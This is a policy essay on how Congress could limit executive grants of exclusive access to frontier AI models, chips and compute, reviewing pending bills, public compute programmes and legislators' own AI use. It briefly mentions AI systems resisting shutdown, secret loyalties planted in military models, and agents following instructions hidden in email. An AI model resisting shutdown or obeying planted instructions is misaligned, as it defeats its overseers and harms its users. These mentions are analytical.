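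This deals with ignorance better than with gridlock. A stronger reply on gridlock is that O'Keefe's prior approval rule would block a deployment if Congress did nothing, whereas today the executive can go ahead. Gridlock would then stop a president from automating criminal investigations to harass opponents, but it would also stop a system that catches fraud fairly. For systems with police powers, the danger of harassment seems serious enough to justify blocking some useful systems too.

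O'Keefe is writing about the government's own use of AI, but Congress could apply the same structure to exclusive grants by requiring a law before any agency takes or awards sole use of a frontier model. This would suit arrangements that take months to plan and years to carry out, such as reserving half of a national supercomputer for one company. Requiring prior approval would effectively ban a launch list that lasts thirteen days, because the list would be out of date before Congress voted.

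H.R. 5022, which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced in August 2025, would require prior approval for exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to Congress.wiki, the Commerce Department would have to approve each shipment after a security review, and Congress would have to pass a joint resolution approving it. The president has to sign a joint resolution like any other law. Companies filed 54 applications for H200-class chips in about five months. At that rate, Congress would have to consider more than 200 applications in two years, but recent Congresses have passed only about 300 laws in that time. The bill would therefore effectively ban these exports, with a few exceptions, such as those for humanitarian uses and American embassies.

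### Conditions on an exclusive grant

Sometimes exclusivity is the price of getting something done. When a federal laboratory patents an invention, a company may refuse to spend money on developing it if competitors can use it too. American patent law lets the agency grant that company an exclusive licence, but only on conditions:

- Exclusivity must be a reasonable and necessary incentive for someone to develop or use the invention, and no broader than that purpose requires.
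- The agency must announce its intention at least 15 days before granting the licence and consider the comments it receives.
- The licence must not tend to reduce competition substantially.
- The company must promise to put the invention into practical use within a reasonable time and report on its progress. If it fails, the agency can end the licence.
- The government keeps the right to use the invention itself without paying.

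The incentive test suits a data-centre lease, because no developer would spend billions on a building if strangers could use the land. It does not suit the GPT-5.6 launch, because OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone and needed no incentive. Exclusivity for security reasons needs a different test, perhaps that defenders would not have enough time if the restriction were shorter or allowed more users. In either case, the agency that wants to make the grant also decides whether the grant meets the conditions, so the 15 days for outside comment are important.

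For purchases, the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires agencies to let all qualified suppliers compete unless one of seven exceptions applies. An agency may limit competition if only one supplier can do the work, if the need is urgent, or if revealing its needs would compromise national security. An official who uses an exception must generally justify it in writing and publish the justification, and larger contracts need approval from more senior officials. Bad planning does not count as urgency, and an urgent contract may last only as long as the urgency requires, normally no more than a year. An agency head who relies on the vaguest exception, the public interest, must tell Congress 30 days before awarding the contract.

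This act controls how a supplier wins a contract but has little effect on how exclusive the contract is. A department could hold a fair competition for a ten-year contract and still end up unable to switch suppliers. Officials can also avoid most of the act by using an "other transaction", a flexible agreement for research and prototypes. They have to open these agreements to competition only as far as is practicable. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with OpenAI was an other transaction.

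Conditions are the best tool when officials can say in advance what the exclusivity will achieve, because a sound grant can still go ahead with little added burden. They do less to stop an official who is determined to favour someone and can write a plausible finding.

### Disapproval procedures

Since 1976, presidents have had to notify Congress of large arms sales and then wait, usually 30 days, before going ahead. At first, Congress could block a sale by a vote of both chambers alone. Since *Chadha*, it has needed a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

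Congress has never stopped a sale with such a resolution. It came closest in 1986, when both chambers voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia, President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. But Reagan had to remove Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the sale to avoid an override. In 2019 President Trump skipped the waiting period by declaring an emergency that covered 22 sales, most of them to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both chambers voted to block some of them, and he vetoed those resolutions. Arms-sale review has given Congress information and some bargaining power, but a president who resists can usually complete the sale.

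The AI OVERWATCH Act would apply the same review to AI chips, as FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, explains. The version Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), would require BIS to send two congressional committees a copy of each licence application for advanced chips bound for China, Russia and four other countries, including the number of chips, the buyer and the licence conditions. BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not help the buyer's country militarily, leave American customers short of chips or shrink America's lead in installed computing power. It could then issue the licence after 30 days, unless Congress had enacted a resolution against it.

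Congress would have less than the full 30 days to pass a resolution, because a president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If the president took all ten, both chambers would have to pass the resolution within about 18 days, and they would then have no time left to override a veto. Mast's bill would use the Senate's arms-sale rules, which let a simple majority force a vote. In the House, a resolution would get priority only after a committee had approved it, so a committee's leaders could hold it back.

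The information might matter more than the vote, because officials would have to produce their analysis before acting and members of both parties would see it. But only the committees would receive it. Someone in Warren's position would learn about a licence sooner but might still be unable to describe it in public.

The same bill would also let BIS designate "trusted United States persons", who could send chips to most of the world without the usual licences as long as they kept ownership and control of them. BIS would have to consult the public, set the standards by regulation and require yearly audits or attestations. A company could check for itself whether it met most of the standards, such as keeping at least half of its computing power in the United States. The process would be far more open than Lutnick's list of partners for Mythos 5, although an unexplained "preference" for chips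 from factories that help revive American manufacturing would leave officials some room to choose.

### Expiry clauses

Unlike a disapproval procedure, which requires Congress to act to stop a grant, an expiry clause ends the grant unless someone acts to extend it. The clause restrains the executive much more if only a new law can extend the grant. Under the National Emergencies Act, by contrast, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one over Iran more than forty times since 1979.

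Bans sometimes need expiry dates too. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman regrets voting for a 1998 defence bill that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He expects the new chip bills to help Huawei in the same way, and notes that it shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Huawei would probably have grown anyway, since Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But Congress did not let presidents relax the satellite rule until the defence bill for 2013. If the 1998 rule had expired after five years, Congress would have had to review the evidence much sooner.

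### What the pending bills would do to executive power

Most AI bills before Congress in late 2026 would regulate developers, exporters or chip buyers. Several would also give officials new powers over models, and only some of those powers have useful limits. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need reintroducing.

| Bill | New power for officials | Limit on officials | Status in early December 2026 |
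|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Designating trusted American companies (first version) | A ban on some chip sales; 30-day review in earlier versions | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requiring chips to carry tracking or monitoring | Little | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Controlling more foreign chip-making equipment | Officials must impose controls after talks with allies | Cleared for the final defence bill |
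| FRONTIER Act | Emergency orders against models | Expiry dates; no other route for the same danger | In House committees; a sponsor is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown orders after an incident | Report to Congress and court review; no expiry date | In a House committee |
| American AI Security Act | Compulsory review before release | A deadline, after which the developer may release | In House committees |

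The FRONTIER Act does the most to constrain officials who want to restrict a model. Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four others introduced it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines this as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

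Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, a provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, and a final order after 90. The secretary can renew a final order repeatedly, but must make a new written finding each time. Congressional committees receive every order within three days. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other action that officials took for that reason.

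An official could avoid this limit by giving another reason. Lutnick based the June directive on emerging technology and foreign military intelligence, not on catastrophe. A court could look for the real reason, but Anthropic would have needed evidence of it. The bill would also let the secretary restrict a model's use by "particular persons or categories of persons". He could suspend a model for everyone except those on a list he chose, so Congress might accidentally give partner lists a clear legal basis.

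Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was revising the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new outline would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but she had not yet released the text. It is therefore uncertain whether the limit on other officials will survive.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day, would restrain officials less. A draft from ten days earlier, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the homeland security secretary order a developer to restrict or shut down a system after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a system resisting shutdown, or unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

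The secretary's order would have to be proportionate, and a federal appeals court could review it. But it would have no end date, and the secretary would have no deadline for reporting it to Congress. If he ignored a developer's request for reconsideration for five days, that would count as a refusal. He could also deny a model to named users by making the developer cut off those he identified as a risk.

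Lieu and Moran cited the events of 12 June when they introduced the bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Their bill would not have prevented those events. The Commerce Department would have kept its existing power, and the homeland security secretary could not have used the new one because a jailbreak alone is not a covered incident. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wanted a vote before the end of the year.

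Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would make the voluntary preview in Trump's June order compulsory. According to MeriTalk, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to examine a new model, with a possible 30 more, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so officials could no longer delay a launch simply by not answering. Until the deadline, though, the agency would hold much of the approval power that Trump expressly declined to create in his order.

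### The chip provisions in the 2027 defence bill

The chip bills were much closer to becoming law than any of the bills about models. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that the Act's sponsors got it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July. By November that version also contained the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, and the White House had added provisions on remote access to chips, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The administration had not endorsed the measures, but its help with the wording suggests it could accept at least some of them.

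On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three measures needed to enter the final defence bill, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the text and Congress had not passed the final bill. It was likely to pass, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

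Accounts of the revised AI OVERWATCH Act differ. Eastland reports that it aims to keep chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line from China for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban. Neither account establishes whether the revised bill keeps the 30-day review, which was in the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January by 42 votes to 2. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes that version as banning the most powerful chips and requiring licences, which Congress could block, for weaker ones.

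If only the ban remains, the act will have little effect on the licences that BIS has granted. Those licences cover the H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell, and Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips. The ban would turn his current policy into law, which is useful if he or a successor changes course. But he could still choose who receives the H200, so the review matters more than the ban for preventing favouritism.

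Congress can also create privileged access itself. In 2025 it considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on AI chips that Nvidia wanted to sell abroad. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. Such a rule still favours some buyers over others, but because it is published and covers every American buyer, it is much less open to abuse than a private list.

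### Eighteen days in June

Lutnick's directive barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two models on 12 June, and he lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June. Under arms-sale rules, he would have had to wait until 12 July to act, which would be useless in an emergency. If the directive had taken effect immediately and Congress had been given 30 days to cancel it, that period would also have ended on 12 July, 12 days after he lifted the controls. The exemption for trusted partners lasted only four days, from 26 to 30 June.

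A short emergency power would fit these events better. Congress could let the commerce secretary restrict a model for seven days if it met criteria the department had already published. The secretary could extend the restriction once, for 14 days, after sending his reasons to Congress and publishing a summary. After 21 days, only a new law could keep the restriction in force.

| Date | What happened | What the emergency power would have required |
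|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Lutnick restricted two models without explaining the danger | A statement of which published criterion each model met |
| 19 June | The restriction continued | Reasons to Congress and a public summary, or an automatic end |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempted about 100 partners | The same exemption for anyone who met published terms |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifted the restriction but reserved the right to reconsider | A new order, based on new facts, for any later restriction |
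| 3 July | Nothing, as the restriction was over | An automatic end if it had still been in force |

The restriction might still have lasted 18 days, because Lutnick could have extended it on 19 June and lifted it when he did. But Anthropic could have used a published standard to test its claim that GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June would have received his reasons the next day, or the restriction would have ended. An organisation missing from the partner list could have applied to join it.

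Attackers can learn from published criteria which abilities worry the government. The department could reduce this risk by publishing a general standard, such as the ability to find serious flaws in widely used software without expert help, and keeping its test questions secret.

The emergency procedure in the FRONTIER Act would have been too slow to make as much difference. A provisional order could have lasted until 27 July. Courts could not have reviewed it before a final order, except on constitutional grounds, and the secretary would have had 30 days to decide a request for a hearing. He would not have had to publish the order. The main improvement would have been that congressional committees received a copy, with a preliminary explanation, by 15 June.

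### An illustrative clause

The following illustrative clause combines a general ban, approval by statute and a short emergency exception. It is not ready to be introduced as legislation.

> No officer of the United States may, under any law, grant a person exclusive use of a frontier model or of compute, unless an Act of Congress specifically authorises the grant. In an emergency, an officer who has published the reasons and the criteria for choosing the recipient may make such a grant for up to 21 days. Use is exclusive if one person, or a closed list of persons, may use a resource while an act of government keeps others from using it.

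The clause would apply to Tencent's export licence, as the drafter presumably intended, because a BIS official granted the licence, only a closed list of Chinese companies could import the H200, and the licence requirement kept other companies out. But it would also apply to a hospital in Malaysia that needs a licence for a few advanced chips, because other Malaysian buyers need licences too. The definition is too wide, since Congress does not want to pass a law for each hospital.

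The definition could exclude permissions that applicants can get by meeting published terms, provided the terms are precise enough for applicants to check for themselves and officials must decide by a deadline. Without those two requirements, the definition would be too narrow. BIS would point to its published terms for the H200, which include a duty to identify certain foreign users who will access the chips remotely, as Mondaq explains. The clause would then no longer cover Tencent, even though officials can still interpret some of those terms as they like or leave an application waiting.

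A sole-source contract causes different problems. Suppose the Energy Department signs a two-year contract, without competition, for the whole capacity of a new data centre. Officials could argue that no act of government is keeping other customers out, because the department merely bought the capacity first. The department is also the user, and American courts normally presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government. The clause would therefore not cover sole use by an agency, which is what Davidson and colleagues fear most.

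Adding agencies and contracts to the definition would fix this, but it would also catch the few servers that a department reserves for its payroll, so the clause needs a minimum amount of compute. The broader definition would also catch a targeting model that the Pentagon trained on classified data and cannot safely share. An exception for such models is reasonable, but officials would be tempted to fit other grants into it, so it should expire unless Congress renews it. The company that wins the contract also has a privilege, since nobody else could bid for the department's money. The clause does not deal with that privilege, but the rules on competitive contracting already do, unless the department uses an "other transaction".

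A better definition might read:

> Use is exclusive if one person or agency, or a closed list of them, may use a resource while an officer's order, licence or contract bars others from using it. Use is not exclusive if any applicant can get the same permission by meeting published terms that it can check itself, and officers decide each application within 30 days. This section applies to compute only above the amount stated in this Act. It does not apply to a model trained on classified data until two years after enactment.

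Under this version, Tencent's licence would need approval by statute. The Malaysian hospital's licence would not, if BIS published precise terms and met the deadline. Whether the data-centre contract needed approval would depend on its size. The GPT-5.6 list would probably escape the requirement, because officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch rather than using an order, a licence or a contract.

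## Widening access: public compute, several suppliers and the legislature's own use

A ban on exclusive grants removes a legal barrier but doesn't provide anyone with computing power. If Congress had stopped officials from influencing the GPT-5.6 launch, a university laboratory could have used the model thirteen days sooner, but it would still have lacked the computing power to build anything like it. A legislature that wants wider access has to add users or suppliers, for instance by paying for computing time, buying from several companies or getting better tools for itself.

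### Who hands out public computing time

The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource. The National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds much university research, began it as a pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and about 25 companies and non-profits. Researchers and teachers at universities, non-profits and public bodies can apply, as can small companies that already have a federal grant. Applicants describe their project, and reviewers choose among them. Successful applicants get time on a government supercomputer or credit with a private supplier.

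Private partners decide what to donate. At the launch, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research that included AI safety. Anthropic offered access to Claude to ten researchers working on climate change, so researchers who wanted to study how Claude fails had to get access another way.

The pilot also had a weak legal basis. President Biden had required it through an executive order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The pilot continued because the new administration chose to keep it. The CREATE AI Act would establish the programme by statute, but as of 3 August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the bill only as introduced. In 2023, a federal task force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years, about as much as OpenAI planned to spend on compute every 19 days in 2026.

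If Congress does pay, it will have to decide who owns the machines. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* warns that a programme which mostly buys time from the large cloud providers would entrench them further, and argues for a publicly run service that competes with them. Cloud credits get researchers started sooner, since nobody has to build anything. But the money goes to the companies whose control over compute the programme is meant to reduce, and researchers are still those companies' customers when the credits run out.

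California is planning a public cloud service called CalCompute. A state law of September 2025 created a 14-member consortium to design it, preferably within the University of California, and to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. A state cabinet secretary appoints eight members and the two legislative chambers appoint six, so legislators have an unusually direct say in the design. The consortium's work depends on funding from the legislature.

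EuroHPC, an EU body, buys supercomputers jointly with national governments. It allocates the EU's share of the time through open calls, and the host countries allocate the rest. Scientists' proposals go through peer review. Start-ups and small companies can apply through a quicker route and pay nothing for research and innovation work. Under the 2025 rules, the middle tier offered up to 50,000 chip-hours, which would keep 68 chips busy for a month. That is plenty to adapt an existing model to a new language or run safety tests.

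In all these programmes, someone in government still chooses the users, and a rejected applicant may have no other way to get access to a large machine. The published criteria, outside reviewers and repeated rounds keep that choice from becoming the kind of favour that Lutnick's list allowed.

### What a public machine can train

Meta reported using 30.8 million H100-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, a leading open-weight model of July 2024. Dividing that figure by the number of chips in a system gives the hours the system would need to repeat the training if it did nothing else and lost no time to faults.

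| System | Date | Approximate size in H100s | Days to repeat Meta's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| American research pilot, all sites | January 2024 | 5,000 | 257 |
| JUPITER, EuroHPC's largest machine | September 2025 | 24,000 | 54 |
| Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis | July 2025 | at least 230,000 | under 6 |

The American pilot could not realistically train a model on the scale of Llama 3.1, because its chips are spread over many sites. JUPITER could, if Europe's scientists gave up using it for two months. But Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, implies that it took about thirteen times as much computing as Llama 3.1. JUPITER would need nearly two years to train a model of that scale, which would be badly out of date before it was finished.

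Public machines are much better suited to smaller models. In September 2025 Swiss universities released Apertus, an open model they had trained on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. By a rough calculation, this took about an eightieth of the computing used to train Grok 4. Apertus is not a frontier model, but the universities published its training data and methods as well as its weights, so outsiders can study how the model came to behave as it does.

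Public compute is also useful for evaluating models, though much less so for closed ones. A researcher with public compute can thoroughly test an open-weight model, retrain it and examine its internals. But the researcher can only query a closed model on the developer's machines, however many chips the state provides. A legislature that wants independent tests of closed models therefore has to obtain access to the models as well as pay for compute.

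The European Commission has proposed up to five "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Each would have fewer than half as many chips as Colossus had in July 2025. A public programme would have to be much larger to compete at the frontier, and whoever ran it would hold the kind of power that limits on exclusive grants are meant to prevent.

### Buying from several suppliers

In 2019 the Pentagon awarded Microsoft alone a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon sued, and in 2021 the Pentagon cancelled the contract. In December 2022 it signed contracts together worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, so that the four could compete for individual orders.

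The same has happened with AI models. The Pentagon had contracts with four developers in July 2025. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May 2026 it had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies in its classified systems. The eight did not include Anthropic, one of the four developers with contracts in 2025.

Davidson and colleagues would require military AI to come from several suppliers. If one company supplied all of it, a secret loyalty planted in its models could spread through the whole force. Systems from independent developers could monitor one another, provided that no developer was so far ahead that the others' systems could not understand what its systems were doing.

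Having more suppliers does not restrain the government as a customer, though, and it can undermine another proposal in the same report. Davidson and colleagues also want companies to have real bargaining power in government contracts, including the power to veto dangerous projects. When Anthropic tried to keep limits on the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon could do without the company because others were willing to sell. Buying from eight companies protects the state against a disloyal supplier, but it also makes it easier for a president to drop any supplier that refuses him something. Congress would have to write the limits on use into law, since competition among sellers will tend to weaken them.

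Separate developers may also fail together if they rent from the same cloud provider, so a rule requiring two independent suppliers should say how far down the supply chain they must be independent. Each additional supplier also adds security risk, because there is another set of weights to guard and another company's staff to vet.

The Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act, from Republican Pat Fallon in the House and Democrat Elizabeth Warren in the Senate, would require competition when the Defense Department buys cloud services, data infrastructure and AI models. It would also favour arrangements that use several clouds and restrict suppliers' use of the department's data to train commercial products. In August 2026, Steptoe still listed the bill as introduced. Another bill on the same list would give companies an antitrust exemption to coordinate, after written notice, on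 delaying or limiting the release of high-risk models. There may be good safety reasons for this, but it could allow all of a customer's suppliers to withhold the same kind of model at once.

### Moving data and work

A second supplier is useful only if the customer can switch to it. Moving data mostly means copying files, and the usual obstacle is the fee a cloud provider charges for sending them out. Moving a workload, the software the customer runs, is harder. Engineers may have written it for one provider's tools or for Nvidia's chips, and would have to rewrite parts of it to run on Google's chips.

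*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* compares the fee problem to the time when people who changed telephone company lost their number. It suggests a common interface across providers, so that a developer could train a model on one cloud and run it on another, or send the same request to OpenAI's model and Google's. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is a partial step towards this. It gives cloud customers a right to switch after at most two months' notice and bans switching charges from 12 January 2027.

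No such rule can make everything portable. An agency that pays a developer to adapt a closed model to its own records does not receive the adapted weights. If it leaves that developer, it has to pay somebody else to do the adapting again, but a purchasing contract can at least ensure that it keeps its records and test questions.

### Duties to serve on equal terms

American law long required railways and telephone companies to accept all customers and charge them published prices. *An Antimonopoly Approach* would extend versions of this duty to chip designers and manufacturers, cloud providers and some models. A cloud provider that also sells its own model could not then give its developers lower prices or earlier access to computing power than it gives their competitors.

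Congress would have to create the duty by statute, because courts are unlikely to. Under the "essential facilities" doctrine, a competitor can demand access if a monopolist controls something the competitor cannot reasonably duplicate and refuses to share it even though sharing is feasible. Because there are three leading cloud providers, a plaintiff would probably fail to show that any one of them is a monopolist. The Supreme Court has also never adopted the doctrine, and it has held that AT&T, which had no duty to sell wholesale internet capacity to its rivals, did not have to offer them terms on which they could compete.

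Equal treatment is hard to enforce because an inspector has to compare prices, waiting times and technical help across thousands of customers, who may be afraid to complain about a company they depend on. *An Antimonopoly Approach* therefore prefers structural separation, which forbids a company to be in both businesses. A 1906 act did this to railways by banning them from carrying most goods they produced themselves.

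Separating cloud businesses from model development would be easier to check than an equal-terms duty, but it would do more damage. Google would have to give up either its cloud business or its models, and a strict version might stop Amazon and Google from financing Anthropic, one of only five leading developers. An equal-terms duty on cloud capacity, with published prices and an exception for customers who fail a security check, seems the better first step. The exception also needs published criteria, or the provider will hold the approval power that the legislature took from officials.

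### The cloud cases

Competition authorities have been slow to act on this. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority finished a long investigation of cloud services in July 2025 and found that competition was not working well and that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider in a year. The investigators recommended that the authority consider, early in 2026, using newer powers to investigate Amazon and Microsoft, which could lead to binding rules on how they treat customers.

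In November 2025 the European Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's rules for the largest platforms. It hoped to finish them within twelve months. In a third inquiry, it is also examining whether those rules, which the EU wrote mainly for consumer platforms, suit cloud services. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission opened a broad investigation of Microsoft in late 2024. Its staff reported in January 2025 that partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers could make it harder for other developers to get compute and for the developers in those partnerships to switch providers.

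A case that begins with a two-year inquiry and ends with a designation is too slow to help a start-up that needs chips this quarter, but it may still affect cloud contracts over the next decade.

### The aluminium plants

In 1940 the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) was the only American producer of new aluminium. Aircraft factories needed far more than it could make, so the government paid for new plants and had Alcoa build and run most of them. By the end of the war the government owned more than half of the country's smelting capacity.

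In the Surplus Property Act of 1944, Congress told the officials selling war plants to discourage monopoly and foster independent competitors, and required them to report to Congress on the aluminium plants before disposing of them. In March 1945 a federal appeals court held that Alcoa had an illegal monopoly, but put off the remedy until the government had sold the plants.

The officials ended Alcoa's leases and passed most of the plants to two other companies, Reynolds and Kaiser, for much less than the government had paid to build them. The new operators also needed Alcoa's permission to use a patented process at a large Arkansas plant that turned ore into alumina, the raw material for smelting. Under pressure from the government and the court case, Alcoa licensed the patents without charge.

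By 1950 Alcoa had about 51 percent of the country's capacity, Reynolds 31 percent and Kaiser 18 percent. A judge then declined to break Alcoa up. The sales had helped turn one producer into three, an achievement that came quickly compared with the end of the East India Company's monopoly. But it was a limited achievement. The three tended to charge the same prices, and other companies entered only later in the 1950s. Other government support also helped the newcomers. Reynolds had started smelting in 1941 with a government loan, and both Reynolds and Kaiser benefited from government purchases during the Korean War.

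This is harder to do for AI because the government owns so little. It had half of the aluminium industry to dispose of in 1945, whereas public computers made up a tiny part of the world's AI compute in 2025. Chips also go out of date within a few years, while a smelter can run for decades. The closest modern equivalent to an aluminium plant is probably land with a large power connection, such as the Energy Department's sites at Oak Ridge and Paducah. Congress could tell the department to prefer capable bidders that do not already lead the market, as it told the officials selling government plants in 1944. The drawback is that a company without dozens of data centres is more likely to fail halfway through building one.

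### First call on chips

The GAIN AI Act would have required a company seeking a licence to sell advanced chips to China or another country of concern to certify that American customers had the first chance to buy them. The version the Senate passed in 2025 as part of the defence bill would also have required the company to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and was not offering the foreign buyer better terms. Congress left that version out of the final bill, and a separate one had not moved beyond introduction by August 2026, according to Steptoe.

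The bill would still have created a privilege, but Congress would have granted it instead of the executive. Its rule would have bound sellers, letting an American buyer purchase a chip that a Chinese buyer was ready to pay for. The rule covered every American buyer but would have favoured some in practice. A right to buy first is worth most to companies with the cash and data centres to use it, so a university that wanted 200 chips would have been ahead of Tencent in the queue but still behind Microsoft, which publicly supported the bill.

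Congress could correct this by reserving part of the supply for small buyers. Parliament did something similar in 1793, when it made the East India Company set aside 3,000 tons of shipping a year for private traders. The reserve would need a limit on buyer size that large companies could not evade by buying through subsidiaries. The approvals for Tencent have already shown this problem.

### What Congress can use

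Congress itself has been a late and cautious customer for AI. In March 2026 the Senate's sergeant at arms, who oversees the chamber's cybersecurity, approved Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for use with official Senate data. Each employee could have one free licence for Gemini or ChatGPT in addition to Copilot, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. Earlier permissions covered only research and non-sensitive data. Copilot can access only what a user types or pastes into it and cannot search the Senate's files or email.

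As of September, Senate staff could not use agents, AI systems that carry out a series of tasks by themselves. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) lists OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code among the tools the sergeant at arms had not authorised. Senators were therefore writing rules for products their staff could not try at work.

The House allows the same three chatbots and Anthropic's Claude. It bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and about half were in use by August 2026, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). House staff may not enter constituents' personal details or let a chatbot finalise legislation. Most of the people the Post interviewed did not know the rules, and none could recall anyone being punished for breaking them. One office submitted an amendment to the defence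 bill with part of its conversation with Claude still in the summary.

Neither chamber publishes its rules or a list of approved tools. Aubrey Wilson of the PopVox Foundation, a non-profit that helps legislatures use technology, told FedScoop that this makes it hard to compare Congress with the executive agencies it oversees.

The gap was wider for restricted models. In April 2026 a Commerce Department centre was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, while staff of at least three congressional committees had held or asked for briefings about it, according to a Politico report cited in Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that the two companies briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff later that month. In May, Anthropic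 executives demonstrated the model to the committee's members. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) adds that the general who runs the National Security Agency, which reportedly had access to the model, briefed the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee.

None of these accounts describes anyone in Congress using Mythos for Congress's own work. Members learned about the model from the company that sells it and from an agency they are supposed to supervise.

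### Other parliaments and the courts

Italy's Chamber of Deputies presented three AI tools of its own in July 2025, including one that helps members research legislation. The European Parliament has used Claude to make its archives searchable, but in February 2026 it switched off the built-in AI features on members' work devices because its technical staff could not yet establish what data those features sent to outside companies. A legislature can reasonably use an outside company's model on public archives while switching off AI features on devices that hold members' unpublished draft amendments.

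Judges in England and Wales have Copilot Chat on their official devices, with guidance that warns against relying on it for legal research. American federal courts issued interim guidance in July 2025 that permits AI but cautions judges against delegating decisions to it. That month, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and both later told the Senate that someone on their staff had used a chatbot in drafting. One bill in Congress would have the Attorney General, a member of the executive, set up a task force to study AI speech-to-text tools in courts.

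### The case for giving legislators better models

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that governments will use the strongest AI in the areas where they alone have power, such as the military, surveillance and law enforcement. Fewer people will then be able to refuse an unlawful order, as Davidson and colleagues also warn. Developers often cannot see what an agency does with their models, because government contracts may forbid them to keep the data. Oversight then falls to legislatures and courts, which often lack both access to the models and the capacity to use them. Meanwhile, the June order gives parts of the American executive early access to new models.

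Forethought wants both branches to use more AI, with training, custom tools and technical fellows. One reason is that a committee would need its own AI to read the written records that AI systems can leave of almost everything they do. In principle, these records make AI systems easier to audit than people.

In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic claimed that GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. A committee with access to both models and a few competent testers could have checked this within days. Instead, four House members had to write to Lutnick with their questions.

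Access to a model would not have shown legislators what intelligence Lutnick had seen, and a chatbot licence provides far less computing power than an agency's budget can buy. Better tools help a legislature most when it already has the records but lacks the time to read them, while a subpoena is more useful when officials withhold them.

### Security and partisan use

Some of the security worries are well founded. An agent with access to a senator's files could leak them, or follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in an email. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute told NPR that the risk of data leaving Congress is significant but not the best reason for refusing these tools. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology industry group, called security a pretext and said that large companies use agents on sensitive customer data. His members would gain from selling agents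 to Congress, and attackers have more reason to target the Senate's email than a company's customer list.

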